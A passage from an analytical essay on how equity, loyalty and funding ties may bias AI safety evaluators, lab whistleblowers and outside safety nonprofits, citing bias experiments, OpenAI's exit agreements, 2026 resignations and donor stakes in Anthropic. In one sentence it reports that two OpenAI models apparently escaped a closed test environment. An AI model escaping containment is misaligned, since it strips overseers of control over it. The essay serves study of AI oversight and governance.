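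The agents knew that they were biased but badly underestimated how much, which bears directly on the Anthropic employee's claim not to notice any effect. When the researchers asked the agents how far their role had shifted their valuations, the sellers' agents said it had raised them by about $0.9 million and the buyers' agents said it had lowered them by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for roughly $1 million of a $7.8 million gap. In a follow-up experiment, 57 percent of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', and only 25 percent were right.

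Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists are the closest match, since they assess how dangerous someone is. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 of them to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give offenders higher scores on two standard risk-assessment instruments.

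The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score from the prosecution's experts would be higher than about 80 percent of the scores from the defence's experts. Other differences were smaller, and the researchers found the bias only among some of the experts. But these were specialists using instruments designed to make their judgements consistent. Outside an experiment, lawyers might pick experts who already agree with them, but here the researchers decided who worked for which side, so that cannot explain the result.

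Murrie told Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that even after participants saw how their scores compared, they thought other kinds of expert were the ones vulnerable to bias. Experts in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

### Is it the money or the company?

No participants in these experiments received shares, but the results provide some support for the Anthropic employee's view that surroundings matter more than money. Moore and his co-authors paid some agents a fixed $9 and others $3 plus 50 cents for every million dollars by which the sale price favoured their client. A third group received $3 and hoped for up to $10 of further business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. Even agents on the fixed fee favoured their clients, though they gained nothing by it.

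One possible reason, the researchers suggested, is that a person who takes a side for money can tell herself so and keep her beliefs, while someone who takes a side out of loyalty has no such excuse and comes to believe what she has been saying. This explanation is speculative, and the experiment is weak evidence that money has no effect. Each combination of role and pay included only about nine agents, and an agent who shifted the price by $2 million earned an extra dollar, so it is hard to infer how people behave when a decision could cost them half a million dollars.

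If loyalty causes most of the bias, paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would leave most of it in place. Keeping evaluators apart from the people who want the release might reduce it. In the follow-up experiment, agents who never met their clients favoured them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for agents who sat beside theirs. But this difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that distance helps.

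The influences of money and surroundings are also harder to separate at a lab than the employee's comparison implies. Anthropic's staff reportedly held $232 billion of equity at the listing, so a finding that cut the share price by 5 percent would cost them about $11.6 billion in total. Even an evaluator who had refused shares would have to report the finding to colleagues and friends who stood to lose money, so some of the social pressure on her would come from their equity.

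A smaller bias can still do harm when there is a larger one. One reader of the exchange accepted that a person's judgement probably suffers more when all their friends and colleagues believe something than when they own equity, but concluded that people at labs should both refuse the equity and have a plan for dealing with their friends' influence. The reader thought that pessimists about AI needed such a plan too, but that it was fair to expect more of people whose company might destroy the world.

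### How far the experiments apply to AI evaluators

In the experiments, as in safety evaluation at a lab, experts judge ambiguous evidence, know which answer their employer would prefer, and may not find out for a long time whether they were right. The bias in the experiments arose within an hour or so, while a lab employee may spend years among people who want the model released. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals can become compromised without realising it.

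But many safety researchers chose their work because they fear AI, and few auditors have a comparable motive. A safety researcher may feel more loyal to the cause of safety than to the company. She may also win her peers' respect by finding something alarming, which would bias her towards judging a model unsafe. If a lab hired her to look for dangers, her role is more like a prosecutor's than a defence expert's. Her shares and her role may then bias her in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

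She also has stronger incentives to be right than a $3 bonus. If she clears a model that goes on to cause a disaster, she could lose her reputation or, in the worst case, her life. Moore and his co-authors didn't punish biased answers in their experiments, and they considered this perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to real professions. But they doubted that punishment would cancel the bias, because the rewards for pleasing a client are immediate and certain while the penalties are remote and uncertain. That seems even more true of AI, because a release can raise the share price within days and may never lead to a catastrophe.

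On this evidence, working for a lab probably makes an evaluator somewhat more likely to read ambiguous results as reassuring, even if she is honest and experienced. Owning shares probably adds to the effect, but nobody knows by how much. The experiments also give little reason to trust anyone's impression that they are unaffected, including Carlsmith's and the Anthropic employee's.

Comparing the opinions of lab staff with those of outsiders wouldn't show whether shares cause bias, because people who think AI is fairly safe are more willing to work at a lab. Researchers could instead copy the design that Murrie and his colleagues used. They could give evaluators from several labs the same ambiguous test results, tell some that the model came from their own employer and others that it came from a rival, and ask whether it was safe to release. If evaluators were more lenient towards their own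 employer's model, the researchers could check whether those with the most shares were the most lenient. Seniority would complicate this check, since people who joined early tend to have more shares and more experience. A lab could avoid the problem by giving shares to a randomly chosen half of its new evaluators and the same value in cash to the rest.

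## Do shares keep researchers from speaking out?

Owning shares gives an evaluator reasons to keep her worries about a model to herself, even when she has judged it correctly. In 2024 a journalist found that OpenAI had been using its employees' equity to stop them criticising the company after they left. OpenAI dropped the practice, and by autumn 2026 researchers at several frontier labs were openly criticising the industry. But they mostly warned about AI in general and disclosed much less about particular failures at their own companies.

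### How equity can buy silence

Any shareholder has some reason not to publish news that would lower the share price. An employer can strengthen that reason in four ways:

- Unvested shares. An employee who resigns in protest, or loses her job for speaking, normally forfeits whatever has not vested.
- Threats to vested shares. The company claims a right to cancel or buy back equity that a former employee has already earned.
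- Exclusion from sales. A private company that decides who may take part in its tender offers has a lot of power over former employees.
- Non-disparagement clauses. The employee promises not to criticise the company, in return for severance pay or as a condition of keeping her shares.

Unvested shares can keep people quiet even if the company never intended this, because vesting is meant to make leaving expensive. The other three require written terms, and OpenAI's documents contained all of them.

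Most technology workers sign a confidentiality agreement when they join a company. That agreement covers secrets, such as unpublished test results, while a non-disparagement clause also covers opinions and facts that anyone can look up.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, and announced in April 2024 that he had resigned. On 11 May he confirmed on LessWrong that he had refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He thought he was giving up equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

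Few outsiders knew about the agreement, because people who signed it also promised not to mention it. On 17 May Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, published its terms. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI, and those who refused or broke the promise could lose all their vested equity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision.

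Piper's second report, on 22 May, cast doubt on Altman's account. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that held employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely. Under these documents, people who left lost their vested equity unless they signed a release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed, and it had complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

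In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign. When one asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat and wrote that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers. This was consistent with Altman's claim that the company had never taken equity back, but shares are worth little more than cancelled ones to someone who has no other way to sell them.

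On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit documents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also releasing former employees from their existing promises, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity, although he had good reason to expect to lose it when he refused to sign.

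OpenAI changed its rules on selling shares a month later. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), in at least two earlier tender offers current employees could sell up to $10 million of shares, while former employees could sell only up to $2 million. OpenAI had also excluded former employees who worked for competitors, which was a serious restriction for safety researchers because they often move to another lab.

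Under the new policy, everyone could sell up to the same limit, and people at competitors could join the sales. Current employees would still come first if sellers offered more shares than investors wanted. The new rules were in use by December, and Fortune (2024) noted that they might allow Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark to sell any OpenAI shares they owned.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

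On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

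1. Companies would not use agreements to forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with "any vested economic benefit".
2. Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies would support open criticism, as long as it protected their trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

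All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, even though the company had withdrawn its threat to vested shares twelve days earlier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The threat to vested shares was therefore probably not the only thing keeping people quiet. An employee who criticised OpenAI could still lose her job and her unvested shares, or damage her relationships with colleagues.

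Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the group's allegations thin. In the newspaper article accompanying the letter, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the signers' agreements with their employers might have kept them from saying more.

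That explanation is plausible, because someone with a duty of confidentiality can call a company reckless but cannot publish the document that would prove it. The first principle would not have changed this. William Saunders, another signer, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that it covered public information and personal opinions that reveal nothing confidential. Only the fourth principle, which would require the most from companies, would have protected someone who published secrets.

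### Company policies and the law since 2024

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had begun removing them on 1 June and would not enforce those that people had already signed. OpenAI published a policy in October 2024 that bans retaliation against employees who raise concerns, and expanded it in January 2026. AIWI warned that these protections might be voluntary rather than legally binding.

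The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on whether they say clearly that their agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. In January 2026 it gave Anthropic ten out of ten, and OpenAI and Google seven each. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received zero.

California passed a law on frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and makes it easier for them to prove retaliation and get a court order stopping it. But the protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, and only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. An engineer who trains models and posts a warning on social media would probably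 meet neither condition.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill still before Congress in early 2026, would go further. It would stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to block good-faith reports of AI dangers, and let whistleblowers take their cases to court instead of private arbitration. Those who won could receive double back pay, but for someone paid mostly in equity, the amount would depend heavily on whether courts counted lost shares as pay. In a joint letter with other groups, Transparency International U.S. (2025) warned that a federal measure overriding state AI laws would threaten protections that states had already introduced.

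Whistleblower laws deal with retaliation, so they help least when a researcher loses money for another reason. They don't compensate a researcher who resigns voluntarily and forfeits unvested shares, or one whose shares fall because investors believe her warning.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views in two days.

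Coxon never owned shares in Anthropic, although Forlini wrote that he had given them up. Coxon said in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) that he had worked there for four months, and that employees must stay for six before any equity vests. By leaving, he gave up shares that he would have started to receive in about November, when Anthropic listed. Their value isn't public. Based on the earlier estimate that a mid-level lab researcher receives $630,000 a year in equity, six months' worth would be about $315,000, but a recruit with his experience might have received much more. He kept his equity in OpenAI.

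Giving up this money made Coxon more credible to some people because it countered the suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products. An employee with shares would profit from such advertising, but Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills contrasted him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. If Coxon had cared mainly about money, he would probably have waited two more months.

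On balance, he seems to have spoken against his financial interest, even though he holds OpenAI shares. A warning that damaged only Anthropic might have benefited OpenAI, its main rival. But he accused both companies, and a slowdown across the industry would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI shares too.

That is evidence that Coxon was sincere, but he could still be mistaken. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" in overseeing its models. His warning was therefore mainly a prediction about the effects of competition, along with a judgement that building superintelligence under such conditions was irresponsible.

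Critics mainly objected that Coxon's post lacked detail. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and said he had offered no proof of specific negligence that anyone could correct. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed no private information about their practices. Forlini agreed that the post was too vague for the public or regulators to act on, but welcomed the opening it gave to other uneasy researchers.

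Confidentiality may explain some of the vagueness, as it may have in 2024. It explains less of the vagueness about Anthropic, because Coxon said he had not seen the kind of failure there that his critics wanted him to document.

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* pointed out that Coxon also gained something, since he had been talking about a future in independent commentary or at an auditing or transparency agency and would now have more choices than a week earlier. But he could hardly have counted on this. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February with a similar warning, his post drew only about a million views in two days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

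### Critics who kept their jobs

Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". They said this about ten weeks before their employer's listing, when investors were deciding what the company was worth. This is fairly strong evidence that holding equity does not keep every researcher from speaking out.

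Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They signed after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. The letter shows that many people with a stake in AI's growth will publicly support slowing it down. But the signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so an ordinary employee had little reason to think signing would anger her managers. Most lab employees did not sign. Even if every signer had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a fifth of its staff in November.

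Political donations are a better test, because some OpenAI employees gave money to the side opposing their company's president. The president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. Fearn (2026) reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favour stricter safety rules.

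Mission Local found that two of them had given $205,000 of this, and that 16 OpenAI employees had given a total of $86,000 to Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate whom Leading the Future spent $6 million to defeat. US election records name larger donors and their employers, so the company could easily identify them.

These employees probably took only a modest risk. In a statement on political advocacy, OpenAI says that its staff may donate and advise campaigns in a personal capacity. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors have hard-to-replace talents and presumably have job security. Their high pay also lets them make such donations. Equity that an employee can sell may therefore give her more freedom to disagree, since she can afford to donate to causes her employer opposes or to lose her job.

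Anthropic's employees gave much more, including $2.2 million from five of them to Public First, a group that backs candidates who support AI guardrails. These donations are weaker evidence of whether employees feel free to dissent, because Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the same group.

Researchers also pressed their employers directly. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in its legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal.

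By the autumn, Brockman had cancelled a further $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised, and OpenAI had backed an auditing bill in California. Employees told Curi they had helped to change the company's position on regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company based its policies mainly on what it was seeing in its technology. Executives were also facing a public backlash against AI, so it is hard to know how much the researchers achieved.

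### Did speaking out cost them anything?

Several people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name have since done well in the field. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic, and Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center. But people with good prospects may have been more willing to sign by name, so their experience is weak evidence of what would have happened to the anonymous signers if they had given their names.

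Companies also seem to limit how much dissent they tolerate. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi interpreted the dismissals as a signal of how much dissent the company would accept. OpenAI said the employees had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth, and even a justified dismissal could frighten the employee's colleagues.

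Curi reported that a few of the most sought-after researchers receive pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with favourable vesting schedules. Their willingness to speak out is weak evidence of how free junior evaluators, or those whose visas depend on their jobs, feel to do the same.

### What the silence of others can show

Hardly any former OpenAI employees criticised the company before May 2024, but their exit agreements made that silence almost useless as evidence that they had few complaints. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. Signers were also banned from mentioning them, so outsiders could not judge how little the silence showed.

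Only seven former OpenAI employees signed the "Right to Warn" letter, two of them anonymously, after OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Many more might have spoken out if the agreements had been the main obstacle. Most of the others may have had no serious complaint. They may also have worried about confidentiality, future jobs or the value of their remaining shares. The organisers may not have asked many people to sign.

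Researchers could learn more by comparing when employees and former employees first criticise a lab with when their shares vest or they become able to sell them. If criticism often came soon after these dates, money had probably been delaying it. Many people will become able to sell at once when Anthropic's lock-up ends, though those who leave then may also criticise the company simply because they have more time to write.

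Such a study would count general warnings about AI together with disclosures about particular companies, and equity probably affects the two differently. An employee who says that AI could kill everyone is repeating what her chief executive says in public. One who reveals that her company ignored a failed safety test could lose her job and unvested shares, lower the value of the shares she keeps and face a lawsuit. Outsiders have seen few disclosures like this, and they cannot tell how many failures there are to disclose.

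## Are researchers outside the frontier labs financially independent of them?

Lab employees rarely reveal failures at their own companies, so the public relies on outside researchers to find them. Most of these researchers draw no pay from a frontier lab, so they are much freer than lab staff to criticise one. But few have funding unconnected to a lab. More than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety has come from one couple who invested early in Anthropic, and another major donor led the company's first large funding round. Anthropic employees may soon give more than either.

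### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, chooses grants mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 Benjamin Todd, of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, estimated that Good Ventures supplied over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety this way. Many organisations received about 80 percent of their budget from Good Ventures.

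The share has probably grown since then. Coefficient's grants for technical safety research rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. One rough estimate puts donations to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 at $1.6 billion, with three-quarters ($1.2 billion) coming from Coefficient. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter post, gives a much lower share of 30 to 40 percent. That figure covers all funding sources since 2017, and the post's totals for Coefficient contradict each other, so Todd's estimate is a better guide to how much nonprofits depend on one donor.

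Applicants whom Coefficient rejects have few other funders to apply to. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation, wrote in May 2026 that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." Coefficient had declined his request for $1 million, so he is not a neutral source, but Coefficient has made a similar point. In an October 2025 post that Transformer quotes, Coefficient asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

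Very few people decide which AI safety grants to make. In late 2025 Coefficient had three grant investigators on its technical safety team, and a staff member estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Many of them know each other and agree on which dangers matter most. A second or third large fund that hired from the same group would therefore add less variety than one might expect.

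Some kinds of work lost their main funder when Good Ventures changed its priorities. Todd noted that it had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the US, and research on whether digital minds can suffer. It had also stopped funding organisations linked to the rationalist community, including the forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

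Other donors are much smaller, but some have no obvious stake in a frontier lab. The Future of Life Institute received $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum. Jed McCaleb, who also made his fortune in cryptocurrency, endowed the Navigation Fund, which gave away more than $60 million across all its causes in 2025. Older foundations such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan have begun to fund work on AI. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Longview Philanthropy has directed $198 million towards reducing AI risks, though much of Longview's work is advising other donors.

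Governments pay for safety research through their own institutes and through grants, but some of these programmes also use private money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that a $10.9 million programme at the US National Science Foundation was a partnership with Open Philanthropy. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, has Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers.

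The labs also fund outside research directly. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, partly with money from philanthropists. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, may be a far larger source. Its stake was worth about $220 billion when investors valued the company at $850 billion. If the foundation becomes a major funder of safety research, its grantees' funding will depend on OpenAI's value, much as other nonprofits' funding may come to depend on Anthropic's.

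### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz helped finance Anthropic at the start and attended its board meetings as a nonvoting observer. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report from 19 November about his shares. He and Tuna moved them to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that neither would profit personally from selling them. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars.

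The transfer removed the couple's private interest, but the nonprofit has a financial interest in Anthropic for as long as it holds the shares. If it held $5 billion of them and spent 5 percent of its assets on grants each year, a 10 percent fall in the share price would cut its annual grants by $25 million. While it holds the shares, any AI safety researchers it funds also have a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

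The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it is Good Ventures or which researchers, if any, depend on its grants. If it is a private foundation, it has to list its investments in its annual tax return, so the answer may eventually become public. Other kinds of nonprofits disclose much less.

Moskovitz does not act like a donor protecting a share price. On Anthropic's first day of trading, he told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. A grantee who says the same has little reason to fear offending him. Grantees who criticise Anthropic in particular can be less sure, because they have to guess how both Moskovitz and the staff who recommend the grants will react.

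### Jaan Tallinn's stake

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has funded AI safety work for years. Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021 while looking for investors in Anthropic, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). That May, Tallinn led the company's first major funding round, which raised $124 million. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes him as an observer on Anthropic's board. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given $150 million since 2019.

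The business newspaper Деловые ведомости estimated Jaan Tallinn's assets at €15.5 billion when Anthropic went public (*Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic*, 2026). If that estimate is roughly right, he held less than 2 percent of the company at the offering price, even if everything he owned was in Anthropic shares. US rules require a prospectus to list only the holdings of directors, top executives and owners of more than 5 percent, so a stake of this size need not appear. An investor could have held more than $50 billion of Anthropic stock without being listed in the table of owners.

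In September, Деловые ведомости summarised a Wall Street Journal profile that described Jaan Tallinn as earning billions from a technology he fears (*WSJ о Яне Таллинне*, 2026). Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His Survival and Flourishing Fund has also supported MIRI, one of the groups that Good Ventures dropped, so he has been funding some of the strongest opposition to Anthropic's work.

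Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on how well they manage risk. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has advised it on calculating the ratings. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but SaferAI has lowered the company's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and later to the equivalent of 1.7. The falling scores suggest that Tallinn's stake has led to little or no leniency. Anthropic's top ranking is harder to interpret, because the company may simply be more careful than its rivals. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no published conflict-of-interest policy at SaferAI, so readers have to find out about these ties themselves.

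### Holden Karnofsky and Coefficient Giving

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, and helped lead it until 2024. For about three of those years his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic, so his household had a very large financial interest in a company that many Open Philanthropy grantees studied. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic has influenced Coefficient's grants, but claims that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence. That claim is too strong, because Karnofsky no longer works at Coefficient and outsiders can't easily know a funder's internal rules. A milder version of the worry is reasonable, because many of the people choosing grants used to work with him and may still respect his opinion of which projects are useful.

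In a LessWrong post quoted by Transformer, Karnofsky wrote that many Anthropic employees "are socially integrated into the AI safety community" and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares could meet the company's independence condition for outside reviewers and still get most of its budget from people who do.

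### Which organisations refuse lab money

In March 2026 Transformer compared how several AI nonprofits treat donations from the companies and their staff.

| Organisation | Main work | Rule as of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests models for dangerous abilities | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI | Studies trends in AI | Accepts money from large labs |
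| Center for AI Safety | Research and public advocacy | No published policy on gifts from lab employees |
| FAR AI | Technical safety research | No published policy on gifts from lab employees |
| MIRI | Argues for halting superintelligence | No published policy on gifts from lab employees |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Funds reporting on AI and publishes Transformer | Refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees |

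An organisation without a published policy may still turn down gifts case by case, but outsiders can't check whether it does. MIRI may have little need for one, since few lab employees are likely to fund a campaign to end their own work. The Center for AI Safety is more exposed to pressure from a single funder, because it received nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023.

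Read literally, METR's written rule on donations would allow a gift from an early investor or from an Anthropic engineer whom METR never deals with. METR told Transformer that it is much stricter in practice and has declined donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". It has also moved away from Open Philanthropy, the field's dominant funder, which gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022. METR's later donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts.

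METR still depends on the labs for access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic provide these models for testing voluntarily, so a lab that disliked one report could refuse to share its next model. METR could survive that financially, but it would lose the access that makes its tests more useful than those anyone can run after a release.

Tarbell's rule is the strictest of the six, but it doesn't cover every link to a lab. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, and Coefficient's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. The article disclosed Transformer's funding from Coefficient but not the donor's investment.

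Rules about direct gifts also don't cover money that passes through an intermediary. Since November 2025 Coefficient has invited outside donors to contribute to its funds, and on its website it seeks people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. If an Anthropic employee gives to a general AI safety fund and the fund supports a group that evaluates Anthropic, the group may never learn where the money came from. This can protect the group's independence, since the group can't try to please a donor it doesn't know about. But the people who run the fund do know who the donor is and have a reason to keep that donor happy.

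### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Company money can damage trust in a measurement even when nobody has falsified a result, as Epoch's experience with OpenAI shows. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch collected from professional mathematicians to test AI models. Epoch announced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI was paying for it.

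On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with about 2 percent for the best earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. A month later, a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role when they wrote their problems. They had reason to care, because their work was helping OpenAI measure its models in a way that its competitors could not.

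Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch and later a co-founder of Mechanize, accepted much of the criticism. He said Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some contributors, but not all, that a lab was funding the project, and it had not named the lab. Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors, and that future contributors would get clearer information about funding and access from the start.

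OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch was preparing a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent of the problems. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had tested a different version of the model on a different selection of problems, probably with much more computing power.

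Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money made the problems easier or changed how Epoch scored them. The harm came mainly from the secrecy clause, which kept contributors from making an informed choice and kept readers from knowing that the company with the best score had also paid for the test. Epoch could justify accepting the money, but not hiding its source, by arguing that collecting hundreds of original problems from experts is expensive and that without a lab's funding the benchmark might not have existed or would have been much smaller.

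### The predicted bias of Anthropic's donors

Anthropic's founders and employees could soon become the field's largest donors. If 5 percent of the founders' pledges, the employees' matched pledges and the company's match went to AI safety, the total would be about $9 billion at the share price of 23 November. That is nearly six times the estimated donations to all AI safety nonprofits in 2026.

Critics predict that these donors will favour technical research and avoid campaigns to pause AI development. Transformer quoted an Effective Altruism Forum user who expected them to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Alignment research can improve Anthropic's products, and outside evaluations can make its safety policy more credible. But a successful campaign for a pause would probably reduce the value of the donors' remaining shares and of the funds they have set aside for charity.

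Such a bias can appear without anyone ordering it. Donors tend to support people they know and work they understand, and many will rely on advisers from the same social circle. Even if each gift is sincere and well reasoned, groups whose conclusions suit the company can grow much faster than the rest. Some critics compare this with regulatory capture, in which an industry gradually gains influence over the bodies meant to restrain it.

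In a post, Karnofsky argued for methods that help companies reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". His reasoning is practical, since companies under competitive pressure are more likely to adopt safety measures that are less burdensome. But a donor who applied this reasoning consistently would fund very little that threatened a company's growth.

Beliefs alone might produce the same pattern. Most people who think it is wrong to build frontier AI at all do not apply to Anthropic, and people who do join hear its arguments every day from colleagues they respect. Many of them would probably give nothing to a pause campaign even if their shares were worthless. Whether beliefs or money explain the pattern matters for judging the donors' honesty, but it makes little difference to a campaign group that cannot pay its staff.

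Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has made a stronger accusation about current funding. She says Coefficient Giving does not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient may have other reasons. US law bars private foundations such as Good Ventures from funding election campaigns and severely limits their support for lobbying, and large funders tend to avoid public controversy. These reasons do not fully explain the lack of funding, because a pause group can also educate the public, which foundations are allowed to fund. But Moskovitz's call for Anthropic to slow down makes it less likely that he is withholding money to protect the company.

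### Replies to the prediction

One reply is that Anthropic's staff disagree with each other and already fund more than technical research. Transformer reported that by March 2026 they had given $401,250 to four political candidates who favour AI safety regulation. Later donations were much larger. So the prediction is already wrong if it means that these donors will pay only for technical work.

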